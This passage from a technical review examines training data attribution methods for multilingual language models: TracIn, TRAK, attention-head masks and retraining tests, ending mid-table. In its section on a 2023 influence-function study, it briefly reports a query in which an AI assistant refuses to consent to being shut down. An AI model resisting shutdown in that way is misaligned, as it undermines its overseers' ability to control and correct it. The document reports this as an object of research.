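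A run with a new seed might therefore well produce a Spanish share of about 24% again, but with mostly different individual samples. The river example would then illustrate the kind of sample that ranks highly, but its third place for a French pair would be partly due to chance.

Researchers disagree about what attribution should estimate when training is random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) estimates how removing a sample changes the range of models that training could produce. *MAGIC* (2025) instead estimates how one specific model would respond to changes in its training data. Panda and colleagues call a group of samples influential if removing it changes the results by more than the usual variation between runs. They point out that even a reliable average may not settle which sample matters more. For example, removing one sample might raise accuracy by 0.1 points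 every time, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten.

### Adding data for one language

Choenni and colleagues also tried the opposite change, adding 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% more data in one PAWS-X language at a time and retraining. Samples in that language then made up more of both the positive and the negative lists for tests in the same language. But even with twice the data, more than half of the positive list still came from other languages in every case except Korean. The researchers conclude that the model benefits from cross-lingual sharing even when the data is unbalanced.

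Half is a misleading benchmark here. With doubled data, a language's chance level is 33%, so a random ranking would take 67% of the list from other languages. A better comparison would be the share we would expect if the ranking favoured the language exactly as much as before and it simply had more samples to offer. If the balanced share is $s$ and the language now has $r$ times as much data, that share is

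$$\frac{r\,s}{r\,s + (1 - s)}$$

The table applies this formula to the original balanced shares. Its values are expectations, not measurements.

| Extra data | Chance level | German, Spanish | French | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 24% | 25% | 28% | 49% |
| 25% | 24% | 28% | 29% | 33% | 55% |
| 50% | 27% | 32% | 33% | 37% | 59% |
| 75% | 30% | 36% | 37% | 40% | 63% |
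| 100% | 33% | 39% | 40% | 44% | 66% |

Only Korean passes 50%, as in the experiment. We would expect this result if the extra samples were as likely to be listed as the old ones and the model's use of other languages did not change. The rise in the negative shares also makes sense, because more samples in a language mean more candidates for both lists.

English may be an exception. Choenni and colleagues report that its positive share rose rapidly, much like Korean's, and suggest that the large amount of English in pretraining pushes the model towards handling English separately. Simple counting would lead us to expect a rise of 16 points for English and 15 for German, Spanish and French. A clearly steeper rise would need an explanation of this kind, but researchers would first have to confirm it by retraining several models per language.

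The shares for French and German did not rise steadily, but fluctuations of this size can occur without a linguistic cause. Each step adds only 3 to 5 percentage points to their expected shares, which is about the margin of error for a single share with 25 test samples. Each step also uses a newly trained model, which can add further variation.

The extra data also adds content that appears only in German, whereas the original German pairs have translations in the other four languages. If a new pair suits a test sample especially well, it can appear on the list only in German, even if the model would have learned just as much from a French version.

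### Switching off attention heads

In the follow-up, published in the Findings of the NAACL conference in June 2024, Choenni and colleagues examined whether parts of the model specialise in one language. Each of the 12 layers in XLM-R base has 12 attention heads, which compute how much information each token takes from the other tokens. Multiplying a head's output by zero switches it off. A list of ones and zeros for all 144 heads, called a mask, therefore defines a subnetwork inside the full network.

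To find a subnetwork for Korean, Choenni and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on the task in Korean alone. They estimated the importance of each head $h$ by how strongly the loss reacts to turning it down slightly:

$$\text{importance}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $\xi_h$ is the head's entry in the mask, and the average runs over Korean samples $x$. They removed the least important 10% of heads, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until accuracy fell to 95% of its original level. On PAWS-X, this removed 42 heads each for German and Korean, and 56 each for English, French and Spanish. On MARC, it removed 84 heads for Chinese, more than half the network's heads.

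They then applied these masks to the model fine-tuned on all five languages, using the mask for each test sample's language, and counted the top-100 samples again. The in-language share rose by 1 to 8 points in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and language. It did not change for English on XNLI. The English mask for that task included every head in the German and Russian masks, so it was hardly specific to English.

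Choenni and colleagues take the rise as evidence that language-specialised subnetworks arise naturally. However, the average rise is about 3 points, and the in-language share doesn't always change the most. On German reviews, the German mask raised the share of related European languages more than that of German itself. The German share rose from 33% to 35%, while the English share rose from 17% to 24% and the Chinese share fell by 9 points.

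To check whether removing heads at random would also raise the in-language share, they shuffled the German PAWS-X mask three times, keeping the number of heads the same. According to the figures in Choenni's thesis, the German share rose by 2 points with the real mask, fell by 1 point with each random mask, and didn't change with the English or Korean mask. The choice of heads therefore seems to matter, although the difference is small. They ran the control only for German because its rise was among the smallest and so should have been easy for a random mask to match. The largest rise, 8 points for English, has no control of its own.

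TracIn estimates how training steps changed the test loss, but no training step used the masked network, since training updated all 144 heads together. Scores for the masked network measure how closely training gradients would resemble the test gradient if some heads were missing. A change in these scores is therefore not direct evidence of which samples led the original model to its prediction.

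To test the role of attention heads, *Focusing on Language* (2025) gives multilingual language models two contradictory descriptions of the profession of someone called Alice, each in a different language, followed by a question in English. Strengthening or switching off language-specific heads can show whether they affect which description the answer draws on. This test measures a head's effect on the model's behaviour but provides no information about training samples. The paper also identifies heads that contribute to performance in all the languages it tested, though to different degrees.

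### Training with restricted heads

In sparse fine-tuning, the masks also apply during training. Each batch contains one language, only that language's heads are active, and the step updates only the parameters that the mask leaves enabled. Researchers use this method to reduce interference, since a training step on Korean data cannot change heads reserved for other languages. One might therefore expect each subnetwork to rely more on training data in its own language.

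The next table compares ways of using masks on PAWS-X. The first column of figures gives the full model's in-language share, and the others give the change from it in points.

| Test language | Full model | Own mask, testing only | Own mask, training and testing | Random mask, training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23% | +2 | +4 | +9 |
| English | 30% | +8 | 0 | +67 |
| Spanish | 23% | +2 | +5 | +14 |
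| French | 26% | +4 | +6 | +14 |
| Korean | 44% | +5 | −19 | +24 |

With sparse fine-tuning, the Korean share dropped to about 25%, close to the shares of the other languages. On MARC, the Chinese share dropped by 8 points but remained far above the rest. Choenni and colleagues conclude that sparse fine-tuning doesn't always make the network more modular, and that its benefits come at least partly from better sharing between languages.

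Sparse fine-tuning raised the subnetworks' average accuracy from 74.8% to 78.4% on PAWS-X and by about 1 point on MARC. The baseline applied the masks only at test time, to a model that had never trained with heads missing. Training under the same conditions as the test should help regardless of language. The study doesn't show that sparse fine-tuning beats the full network on these tasks.

The last column of the table is the most revealing. Choenni and colleagues shuffled each language's mask and used the random result throughout training and testing. The in-language share rose for every language, and 97% of the influential samples for English tests were English. (The text of both the paper and the thesis gives the rise as 64 points, but the 67 in the thesis's figure is the number that fits a rise from 30% to 97%.)

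These random subnetworks averaged about 56% accuracy across languages. In the Wikipedia part of PAWS, the source of PAWS-X, Zhang and colleagues labelled 44.2% of the pairs as paraphrases, so a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would also score about 56%. A network can therefore have a very high in-language share even when it has learned almost nothing about the task in any language.

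Choenni and colleagues suggest that a random subnetwork has to learn both the language and the task, and so uses up the in-language data before it can benefit from other languages. But the scores could also favour English for the simpler reason that only English training samples were processed with the English mask during training. Their gradients may resemble those of English test samples because of this shared mask, or because of shared words, even if the training samples don't help the model identify paraphrases. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises the same concern about influence functions in language-model pretraining, where a high score may come from a feature that merely accompanies the property a researcher is studying.

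The follow-up counts only predictions that both networks got right, which adds another difficulty. If a random subnetwork nearly always gave the same answer, almost all the test samples counted for it would have the same label. Its shares would then come from a different set of predictions than a working model's, as well as from a different network.

### Why share and accuracy move together

Choenni and colleagues also compared in-language share with accuracy across all languages and checkpoints. On both PAWS-X and MARC, greater specialisation was associated with lower accuracy. They take this to support the idea that sparse fine-tuning works through cross-lingual sharing, because a small subnetwork has to use its limited parameters for several languages.

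The correlation doesn't show that cross-language samples caused the higher accuracy, because training time affects both accuracy and the in-language share. Early checkpoints tend to have low accuracy, and their in-language share is higher. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80% over five epochs while increasing noise in the scores pulls the in-language share down from 50% to 25%. The two would be strongly negatively correlated even if no French sample had ever helped with a Spanish prediction.

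Differences between languages can also produce a negative correlation between in-language share and accuracy. After sparse fine-tuning on MARC, Chinese had an in-language share of about 69% and an accuracy of 71.1%, while the other four languages had shares of 30% to 34% and accuracies between 75.8% and 77.6%. Chinese alone is enough to make the correlation strongly negative, and Chinese may be harder for this model for reasons unrelated to sharing between languages.

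In the final PAWS-X results, unlike the pooled data, in-language share and accuracy are positively correlated, at about +0.7 across the five languages. These shares are calculated by adding the changes in the table to the full model's shares. Korean has the lowest share, about 25%, and the lowest accuracy, 69.9%. English has one of the highest shares, 30%, and the highest accuracy, 83.0%. Five points are far too few to establish a positive relationship, but they suggest that the negative correlation in the pooled data comes largely from the earlier checkpoints.

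Choenni and colleagues point to French, where the share rose most under sparse fine-tuning and accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.8%. German is a counterexample, because its share also rose, by 4 points, but its accuracy improved from 68.0% to 78.8%, the largest gain of any language.

Comparing several runs of the same language at the same epoch would remove both confounders, though another factor could still make share and accuracy vary together. A stronger test would change the amount of cross-language data and measure accuracy directly. Yang and colleagues measured a four-point gain on Korean in a test of this kind, without needing influence scores.

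### Overlap between subnetworks

If two languages use many of the same heads, a training step in one can change more of what the other uses. Choenni and colleagues therefore compared the cosine similarity of each pair of languages' masks with how much each language contributed to the other's top 100 training samples. Languages with more similar masks tended to have more positive influence on each other, but mask similarity had no strong link with negative influence. The researchers call this promising because it suggests that languages could share more of a network without interfering more with each other.

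The plots of positive influence seem to include each language paired with itself. Their axes extend to a similarity of 0.95, but the masks of two different languages have a similarity of at most 0.90. On MARC, the axes also extend to a share of 60%, and no language supplies close to that much of another language's list. A mask always has a similarity of 1 with itself, and each language is its own largest positive source, so five such pairs can create a positive correlation even if there is no relationship between different languages.

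They could also explain why negative influence behaves differently. The largest source of a language's negative list is often another language (on PAWS-X, Korean was the largest source for every language in the full model), so pairing languages with themselves would have less effect there.

The similarity between masks for different PAWS-X languages varies little, from 0.75 to 0.81. The German and Korean masks are about as similar (0.79) as the French and Spanish ones (0.80), so head overlap can't explain why French and Spanish supply many of each other's influential samples while Korean supplies few of German's.

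Choenni and colleagues also tried to control sharing by combining two masks, keeping only the heads enabled in both. They report that this worked for pairs whose separate masks already encouraged sharing. The combined French and Spanish mask raised the French share for Spanish tests by 5 points over the full model, compared with 3 points for the Spanish mask alone. For German reviews, however, the combined German and English mask raised the English share by only 1 point, compared with 4 for the German mask alone. Combining masks had no clear benefit for pairs whose separate masks had not increased sharing.

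## Attribution in models that generate text

When a model generates text, each prediction of a token is a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the possible labels. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss adds up over the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x, \theta) = -\sum_{s} \log p(y_s \mid x, y_{<s}, \theta)$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the formulas for influence scores still apply. But the dot product between a test answer and a training text now has one term for every pair of tokens,

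$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} g_s \cdot h_t$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient for answer token $s$ and $h_t$ the gradient for training token $t$. The influence score is only the total. Suppose a Spanish answer consists of a name and two words with Spanish endings. The table gives invented contributions to each of these tokens from two training texts.

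| Training text | Name | First ending | Second ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, contains the fact | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Spanish, about something else | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The Spanish text ranks first, although only the French one helped the model with the fact. Researchers can avoid this in the test output by scoring only the tokens they care about, here the name. They usually still sum over all the tokens in each training text, because they want to rank whole texts.

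### Tracing changes in cultural values

*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) studies whether fine-tuning a model in one language changes its answers to questions about cultural values in another. Its main model is mT5-small, a multilingual text-generating model with 300 million parameters. The questions come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as work, religion and politics. Earlier researchers had turned the survey into fill-in-the-blank sentences with two possible answers, and professional translators had translated these into 13 languages, including German, Greek, Urdu and Tagalog. One of the 237 sentences is "It is ___ to do interesting work", and the model's answer is whichever of "important" and "unimportant" it gives the higher probability. The paper calls a change from the pretrained model's answer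 after fine-tuning a value shift.

The main fine-tuning texts were parallel translations of the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian, which use four different scripts. Fine-tuning used the same task as pretraining, filling in randomly hidden stretches of text, so it included no survey questions. For comparison, the researchers also used Wikipedia sentences and English news articles.

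After fine-tuning on 2,000 sentences of Bible or Quran text, between 9% and 43% of the answers changed, depending on the languages. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia and news text changed 7% to 35%. The fine-tuning language mattered little, since only 14% of the value shifts occurred with just one of the four languages. The answers also stayed far from those of real people. Fine-tuning on the Bible raised the correlation between the Tagalog answers and the survey results from Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam by 0.12 to 0.23, which hardly shows that the model took on one country's values. The Urdu answers moved further from the Pakistani results.

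Many of these shifts may have little to do with values. If the pretrained model gives one answer a probability of 51% and the other 49%, almost any further training can make the second answer more likely. Choenni and colleagues suspect that the model's confidence varies between test languages. When they fine-tuned on all four languages together, 59% of the Urdu answers changed. Random guessing would change only 50%, so fine-tuning may simply have made certain Urdu answer words more likely in general.

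To find the training samples behind each value shift, the researchers used TRAK, the method that replaces the network with a simpler model built on projected gradients. They kept 4,096 dimensions and took the 100 highest-scoring samples. Then they compared these lists in two ways:

- **Across fine-tuning languages.** A model fine-tuned on Farsi and another fine-tuned on Korean may both change the same German answer. If particular verses caused the change, we would expect the same verses in both lists. Fewer than 5% of the influential samples were parallel.
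- **Across test languages.** A model fine-tuned on Russian may change the same answer in both German and Turkish. With Bible text, up to 62% of the influential samples recurred between test languages for Russian, 49% for Korean, and 20% for Farsi and Hindi.

Choenni and colleagues conclude that the content of the fine-tuning data might not be the main reason for the shifts. They write that the model instead tends to rely on the same samples within a fine-tuning language, whatever the test language.

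The 5% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers don't state which models they traced. They fine-tuned on either 2,000 or 10,000 sentences and held out a fifth, which left 1,600 or 8,000 for training. Two random lists of 100 would share about 6% of their samples if drawn from 1,600 sentences, but only about 1% if drawn from 8,000. An overlap of "fewer than 5%" could therefore be below chance or several times above it.

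The comparison also uses two separately trained models, and lists can change a great deal between training runs. If the training software hid words at random in each language, the Farsi model may have learned to fill in "bread" in a verse where the Korean model had to fill in "morning". The two versions of the verse would then have the same content but different gradients. Comparing two Russian models, trained with different random seeds and different hidden words, would show how much of the disagreement is unrelated to language.

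None of this affects the comparison across test languages, which uses one fine-tuned model and the same training gradients. So 5% and 62% differ partly because one figure comes from comparing two models and the other from comparing one model with itself.

### Samples that rank highly for every question

The recurrence across test languages isn't evidence against content either, since we would expect high recurrence if content mattered. The German and Turkish versions of a question mean the same thing, so a verse about labour that changes the answer about interesting work in German might well do so in Turkish, and so appear in both lists.

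But we would also expect it if a few samples scored highly for every question, including unrelated ones. This can happen with TRAK, as it does with ordinary influence functions, because TRAK gives badly fitted samples extra weight and doesn't divide by the length of the training gradient. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar with a different method in a small transformer trained on modular addition, where each training sample had a global influence across predictions.

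A small number of such samples can produce a large overlap. Suppose 200 of 8,000 sentences have gradients ten times as long as the rest, and all gradients point in random directions. If scores are normally distributed, two unrelated questions would share about 30 of their top 100 sentences, compared with about one if all gradients were equally long. The overlap would be larger if the questions had similar gradients, which is plausible for short fill-in sentences with similar wording. The matrix inverse in TRAK may reduce the effect of long gradients, but how much is unclear.

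Comparing the lists for unrelated questions in the same test language would help decide between the two explanations. If a German question about work and a German question about corruption share 60 of their top 100 samples, we learn little about either answer from the lists. If they share almost none, the recurrence across languages depends on the question, through its content or its answer words. Choenni and colleagues report no such comparison, so their attribution results can't show whether content matters. The shifts themselves support their conclusion better, because news articles and religious texts changed fairly similar numbers of answers, and most shifts occurred with several fine-tuning languages.

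They also computed language shares, using a model fine-tuned on 2,500 parallel sentences in each of the four languages, so the chance level was 25%. Averaged across test languages, the largest shares were for Russian and Farsi when the fine-tuning text was the Bible, and for Russian and Korean when it was the Quran. The Bible pattern held when they retrained with another random seed, a check that the classifier studies lacked. They suggest that Russian may do well because it was the second most common language in mT5's pretraining data, but they attribute the difference between the two books to the content of the fine-tuning data.

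That does not fit well with the conclusion that content may not be the main reason for value shifts. The Bible and Quran datasets also differ in their translators and probably in sentence length. Either difference could make one language's gradients longer in one dataset than in the other and so raise that language's share. A second seed can't rule this out, because the same sentences would probably have long gradients in both runs.

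### English training texts and translated questions

The fine-tuning data is only a small part of mT5's training data. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* scored pretraining texts instead, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading models of the time.

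The study's test of other languages is small and uses two queries, each consisting of a prompt and its completion. In one, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down and the assistant refuses. The other, labelled "water", is a simple factual completion. For each query and model, the researchers found the ten most influential English training texts, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same texts again.

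In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. The researchers take this to suggest that larger models generalise better between languages.

However, the ten texts differed between models, which allows another explanation. In the smallest model, the top texts for the shutdown query shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with it but were unrelated to its subject. Translation removes the shared words, so it's unsurprising that the influence disappeared. The top texts for the largest model shared few words with the query but more of its theme, which survives translation. In one, the computer Hal pleads with a ship's crew not to leave. Scoring one fixed set of English texts in all four models would show whether the larger models transfer more from the same text or only have different texts at the top.

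The finding rests on 160 scores, from two queries, ten English texts, four models and two languages. It doesn't show how English compares with other languages, because the researchers didn't look for Korean or Turkish training texts that were influential for the translated queries. A Korean text might have been far more influential than any of the ten English ones. The researchers also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and scored only one type of layer, so they may have missed more influential English texts.

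According to *Under the Influence*, evaluations on pretraining data don't explicitly verify that high-scoring texts have the property that matters for the model's behaviour. A text about Hal looks relevant when a model refuses to be switched off, but that doesn't establish that the model learned the refusal from it.

A separate test in the 2023 study shows that the order of a text can strongly affect its influence score. The query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 most influential training texts also had English first and Mandarin second. When the researchers swapped the two languages within these texts, the scores fell by at least a factor of ten, according to their summary. In the one example they print in full, the score fell from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

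They suggest that the model processes earlier text mainly in its lower layers and works out the tokens it is about to predict in its upper layers. Learning to predict English after Mandarin would then change different parameters from learning to predict Mandarin after English. Influence functions only describe small changes around the final parameters, so training on one order might still improve predictions in the other over a full training run. Bilingual texts are also hard to count by language, because each belongs to two languages and its score depends on which comes second.

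### Copying and translating during pretraining

A model's final checkpoint can't show when it learned to connect its languages, so in *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model and saved 200 checkpoints. Half of the training text was English, and the other half was split equally among French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They didn't deliberately include parallel data, but some got in, and they estimate that the rate of parallel sentences ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish.

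At each checkpoint, the model was tested on translating single words, with five examples in the prompt. The test has 7,200 word pairs across 72 combinations of source and target language. At first, the model mostly learned to copy. After 9.5 billion tokens of training, it could repeat a word from the prompt 94% of the time, and in the translation test it often repeated the source word or one of the examples instead of translating. At the peak, such copies made up 56% of its answers. After about 11 billion tokens, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translation, such as words in different scripts. By the end of training, at 37 billion tokens, it translated 32% of all pairs correctly.

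To find out which parameters were involved, the researchers used ExPLAIND, a method that splits a change in loss over parameters, training steps and training samples at once. It starts from an exact version of the approximation behind TracIn. For a step from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$, the change in the test loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x, \theta_{s+1}) - \mathcal{L}(x, \theta_s) = \bar g_s(x) \cdot (\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s)$$

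where $\bar g_s(x)$ is the average test gradient along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. TracIn uses the gradient at a single point instead of this average. Eichin and colleagues compute the average from 100 points on the line. They then split AdamW's step into a share $u_{s,k}$ for each training sample $k$, plus a remainder for the routine shrinking of parameters. A sample's share includes its gradients from earlier steps, which AdamW carries forward in its running average. The score for step $s$, parameter $i$ and sample $k$ is

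$$\psi_{s,i,k}(x) = \bar g_{s,i}(x)\; u_{s,k,i}$$

and a negative score means that the sample lowered the test loss through that parameter. For example, let the average test gradient be (2, −1) in a model with two parameters. A French sample that moves the parameters by (−0.03, 0.01) changes the loss by −0.06 through the first and −0.01 through the second, or −0.07 in total. A Spanish sample that moves them by (−0.01, −0.02) contributes −0.02 and +0.02. Its total is zero, although it helped through one parameter and did harm through the other.

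Apart from the small error in the average, the scores and remainders add up to the actual change in loss. But the scores don't predict what would happen if a sample were left out of training. AdamW scales each step using the past gradients of all samples, so removing the Spanish sample would also change the French sample's share. Eichin and colleagues tested their scores for individual training samples against models trained on other data. The scores did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, and none of the methods did well.

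Körner and colleagues used a reduced version that covered only every 500th training step and a sample of the data. They wrote short sentences containing the test words, translated them with software, and added the translations to real training batches at each checkpoint. They then compared the influence of this parallel text on correct translations and on mistaken copies. During the copying phase, the scores identified a set of attention parameters in the first three layers. Changing the values of these parameters showed that they do affect copying. Doubling the values nearly tripled the amount of copying in the final model, while halving them reduced copying of the source word and lowered translation accuracy by less than four points.

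The researchers offer no similar evidence about the training data. The model never trained on the added parallel sentences, so the scores for those sentences estimate the effect such text would have had. The researchers also scored the actual training batches, but they present those results by layer, not by language. How often each word in a pair appeared, and how often both appeared close together, explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first translated the pair correctly.

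Their most useful result for multilingual fine-tuning comes from a different experiment, which combined the bottom and top layers of the final model with middle layers from earlier checkpoints. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's translation accuracy. The middle layers had therefore learned most of what translation requires well before the complete model could make full use of it.

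### What fine-tuning scores leave out

Scores for fine-tuning samples can explain only what changed after pretraining. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a German answer word from 0.45 to 0.55. The loss falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and the fine-tuning samples together account for that fall of 0.20. An untrained model that gave equal probability to each of 250,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.4. The rest of the improvement, including whatever the model learned about German, came from pretraining texts, which have no scores.

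The omission is harder to see in a classifier. The head starts from random values, so the loss starts near chance level and the fine-tuning samples get credit for the whole improvement, including the part that depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

The 2023 study has the opposite gap, because the researchers scored only pretraining texts. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the refusal to be shut down, but they computed the scores using pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant. They explain that their results concern how such a response became available before fine-tuning, not why the assistant gave it. Scoring both stages for the same model would be better, but they leave this for later research.

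An experiment that would take less compute could use the checkpoints that Körner and colleagues released. Their nine languages include all five in the MARC reviews, so researchers could fine-tune an early, a middle and a late checkpoint on the same 10,000 reviews and compare the language shares. If the French share for Spanish reviews rose from one checkpoint to the next by more than it varied between fine-tuning runs, the increase would have to come from pretraining.

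## Retraining tests of whether influential samples matter

If French samples helped a model answer a Spanish question, a model trained without them should do worse on that question. Influence scores only estimate this effect from gradients, while retraining without the samples tests it directly. *LESS*, which selects training data with a formula derived from TracIn, states that such a formula "does not permit counterfactual reasoning". Retraining separately for each sample takes too much compute, but removing a group of samples together takes only one extra run.

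### Removing the top of the list

Choenni and colleagues ran a retraining test to check their scores and decide how long the lists should be. They left out the 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 training samples with the highest scores, retrained XLM-R on the rest, and measured the probability it assigned to the correct label. They did the same for the samples with the most negative scores. If the scores are meaningful, removing the highest-scoring samples should lower that probability, and removing the most negative ones should raise it.

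On PAWS-X, confidence fell when they removed the top samples, and the fall began to level off after 100. They report the same pattern for the negative samples and for XNLI. They therefore set $k$ to 100 and treated samples ranked beyond that as having little influence. Each test sample has its own ranking of training samples, so testing all 125 test samples with five removal sizes at both ends of the ranking would take 1,250 retrained models per task.

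The fall in confidence is the study's best evidence that the lists contain samples that mattered. The levelling off is weaker evidence that the other samples did not, because the test removed at most 250 of 10,000 samples. The test also left many translations in place. In an average list for a Spanish PAWS-X pair, 76 samples come from other languages, and about 43 of those have a Spanish version that isn't on the list, so the model could still learn from that version after the removal. Removing all five versions of every listed pair would better show how much the content matters.

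On XNLI, removing the 100 most negative samples did not raise confidence nearly as much as removing the 100 most positive ones lowered it. Choenni and colleagues conclude that languages interfere with each other less on XNLI than on PAWS-X. But they tested only correct predictions, which often leave little room for confidence to rise. A confidence of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05 but can fall much further. In log-odds, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 is as large as a fall from 0.95 to 0.78. If the model was more confident on XNLI than on PAWS-X, that alone could explain the difference between the two datasets' results.

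### Samples that share the test label

The highest-scoring samples usually share the test sample's label and the most negative ones usually don't, so removing many of either kind also changes the balance of labels in the training data. For this reason, Choenni and colleagues chose the smallest $k$ that produced a consistent change in confidence.

The overall label balance is unlikely to matter much. Suppose half of the 10,000 samples have each label and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. Removing 100 of the 5,000 samples with that label should cut the odds by about 2%, which lowers the probability to 0.898. Removing 250 should lower it to 0.895.

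The balance among similar samples could matter far more. Suppose 400 training pairs reorder a list of names as the test pair does, 200 with each label. Removing 100 that share the test label leaves 100 against 200. If the model's odds for that label follow the ratio, they halve, and its probability drops from 0.90 to 0.82. Removing any other 100 of the 200 pairs with that label would have the same effect. The test would then confirm that the scores find the right kind of sample with the right label, but it couldn't check the order within that group, and that order decides whether a French or a German pair makes the list.

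Several comparisons could separate these explanations:

| Removed instead of the top 100 | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
| 100 random samples | the smaller training set and the randomness of retraining |
| 100 random samples with the test label | the overall label balance |
| 100 samples with the test label and similar wording | whether gradients add anything to a text search |
| 100 random samples with the same labels and languages as the list | whether the choice of samples within each language matters |

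Choenni and colleagues report none of these retraining tests. For a claim about French and Spanish, the most useful test would remove only the French samples from the list of training samples most influential for a Spanish test sample, and compare the result with removing equally many French samples that have the same label but low influence scores. A typical PAWS-X list has about 22 French samples, so the effect would be small, and researchers would have to average over many test samples and several training runs.

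### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Before turning to TracIn, Choenni and colleagues cite *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi, for the point that influence approximations can be less accurate in deep networks. More recent doubts concern fine-tuned language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite two studies, from 2025 and July 2026, in which deleting or upweighting influential samples often had little advantage over doing the same to random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the scores had picked the wrong samples or whether changing a sample's weight is a poor way to change a model.

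The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 samples, each a request and a response. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used influence functions with EK-FAC to score every training sample for its effect on the models' responses to 300 such questions, then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring samples, each set making up 2.5% of the data. They retrained the models with a set deleted, with its weight in the loss doubled, or with its responses rewritten. For comparison, they made the same changes to random sets of the same size. They kept the order of the data fixed across runs.

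If the scores are right, deleting the highest-scoring samples should make a model abstain less, and doubling their weight should make it abstain more. But the effects of both changes were unstable, not consistently larger than those of randomly selected samples, and sometimes in the opposite direction. Trying other weights and sets of 800 or 3,200 samples did not produce the expected pattern either.

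Rewriting the responses worked much better. The researchers kept each request and replaced its response with a refusal such as "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question". The table shows how often each model then declined to answer unanswerable questions.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random samples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
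| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues studied how OLMo2-7B responds to harmful requests. The next table shows its average score on five safety tests, where higher is safer. The model scored 80.5% with unchanged training data.

| Change to 1,600 samples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Random |
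|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Weight doubled | 78.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Rewritten as refusals | 84.9% | 81.8% | 79.7% |
| Rewritten as compliance | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

Deleting the samples that supposedly taught the model to refuse lowered the average by 1.3 points, while deleting random samples lowered it by 3.3. Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful samples also lowered it. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but a useful score should at least have done better than random selection here. Rewriting samples had clearer effects, although rewriting the lowest-scoring ones to show compliance did no more damage than rewriting random ones the same way.

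The success of rewriting shows that the influence scores identify requests where a different response would change the model's behaviour, but not that the original responses had produced that behaviour. Luo and colleagues don't treat the result as a test of what the scores predict, because a rewritten sample has a different gradient. In three of the four models, rewriting the lowest-scoring samples raised abstention most. One plausible reason is that many of these samples originally answered a question that called for a refusal, so rewriting them changed more.

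Two further results suggest that the rankings reflect the data as well as the particular model. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring samples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. When Luo and colleagues rewrote samples chosen using OLMo2-1B's ranking, the other three models generally still changed much more than when they rewrote random samples. A ranking can therefore be useful for a model whose gradients were not used to compute it.

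The results are less encouraging for cosine similarity, the score used in the multilingual studies. Luo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which of OLMo2-1B's training samples to rewrite. Choosing them by EK-FAC influence had the largest lasting effect, ahead of gradient cosine, TRAK and several simpler methods. When they rewrote responses as refusals, most of the alternatives had effects much closer to that of random selection.

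These results are consistent with the fall in confidence on PAWS-X. Choenni and colleagues removed the samples most similar to one test pair and then tested the model on that same pair, in a dataset full of near-identical sentences. Luo and colleagues removed samples chosen for 300 questions together and tested the models on different questions. The second test is harder and comes closer to testing the general claim that a model relies on French when it works in Spanish.

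Rewriting samples could also be useful in the multilingual setting. For a classifier, this means flipping their labels. Researchers could flip the labels of the French samples on a Spanish list, retrain, and compare the damage with that from flipping the same number of other French samples with the same labels. The effect should be larger and easier to detect than that of deletion, because flipped samples push the model towards the wrong answer. The test would show that French samples can change Spanish predictions, but not how much they contributed before the flip.

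### Selecting data for multilingual tests

Another way to retrain is to keep only the influential samples. *LESS* did this for TyDiQA, a test in nine varied languages where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. The researchers took one example per language, scored about 270,000 instruction samples against these examples, and fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring 5%. The TyDiQA scores below are averages over three training runs, except those for the full data.

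| Model trained | All data | Random 5% | 5% chosen with its own gradients | 5% chosen with Llama-2-7B's gradients |
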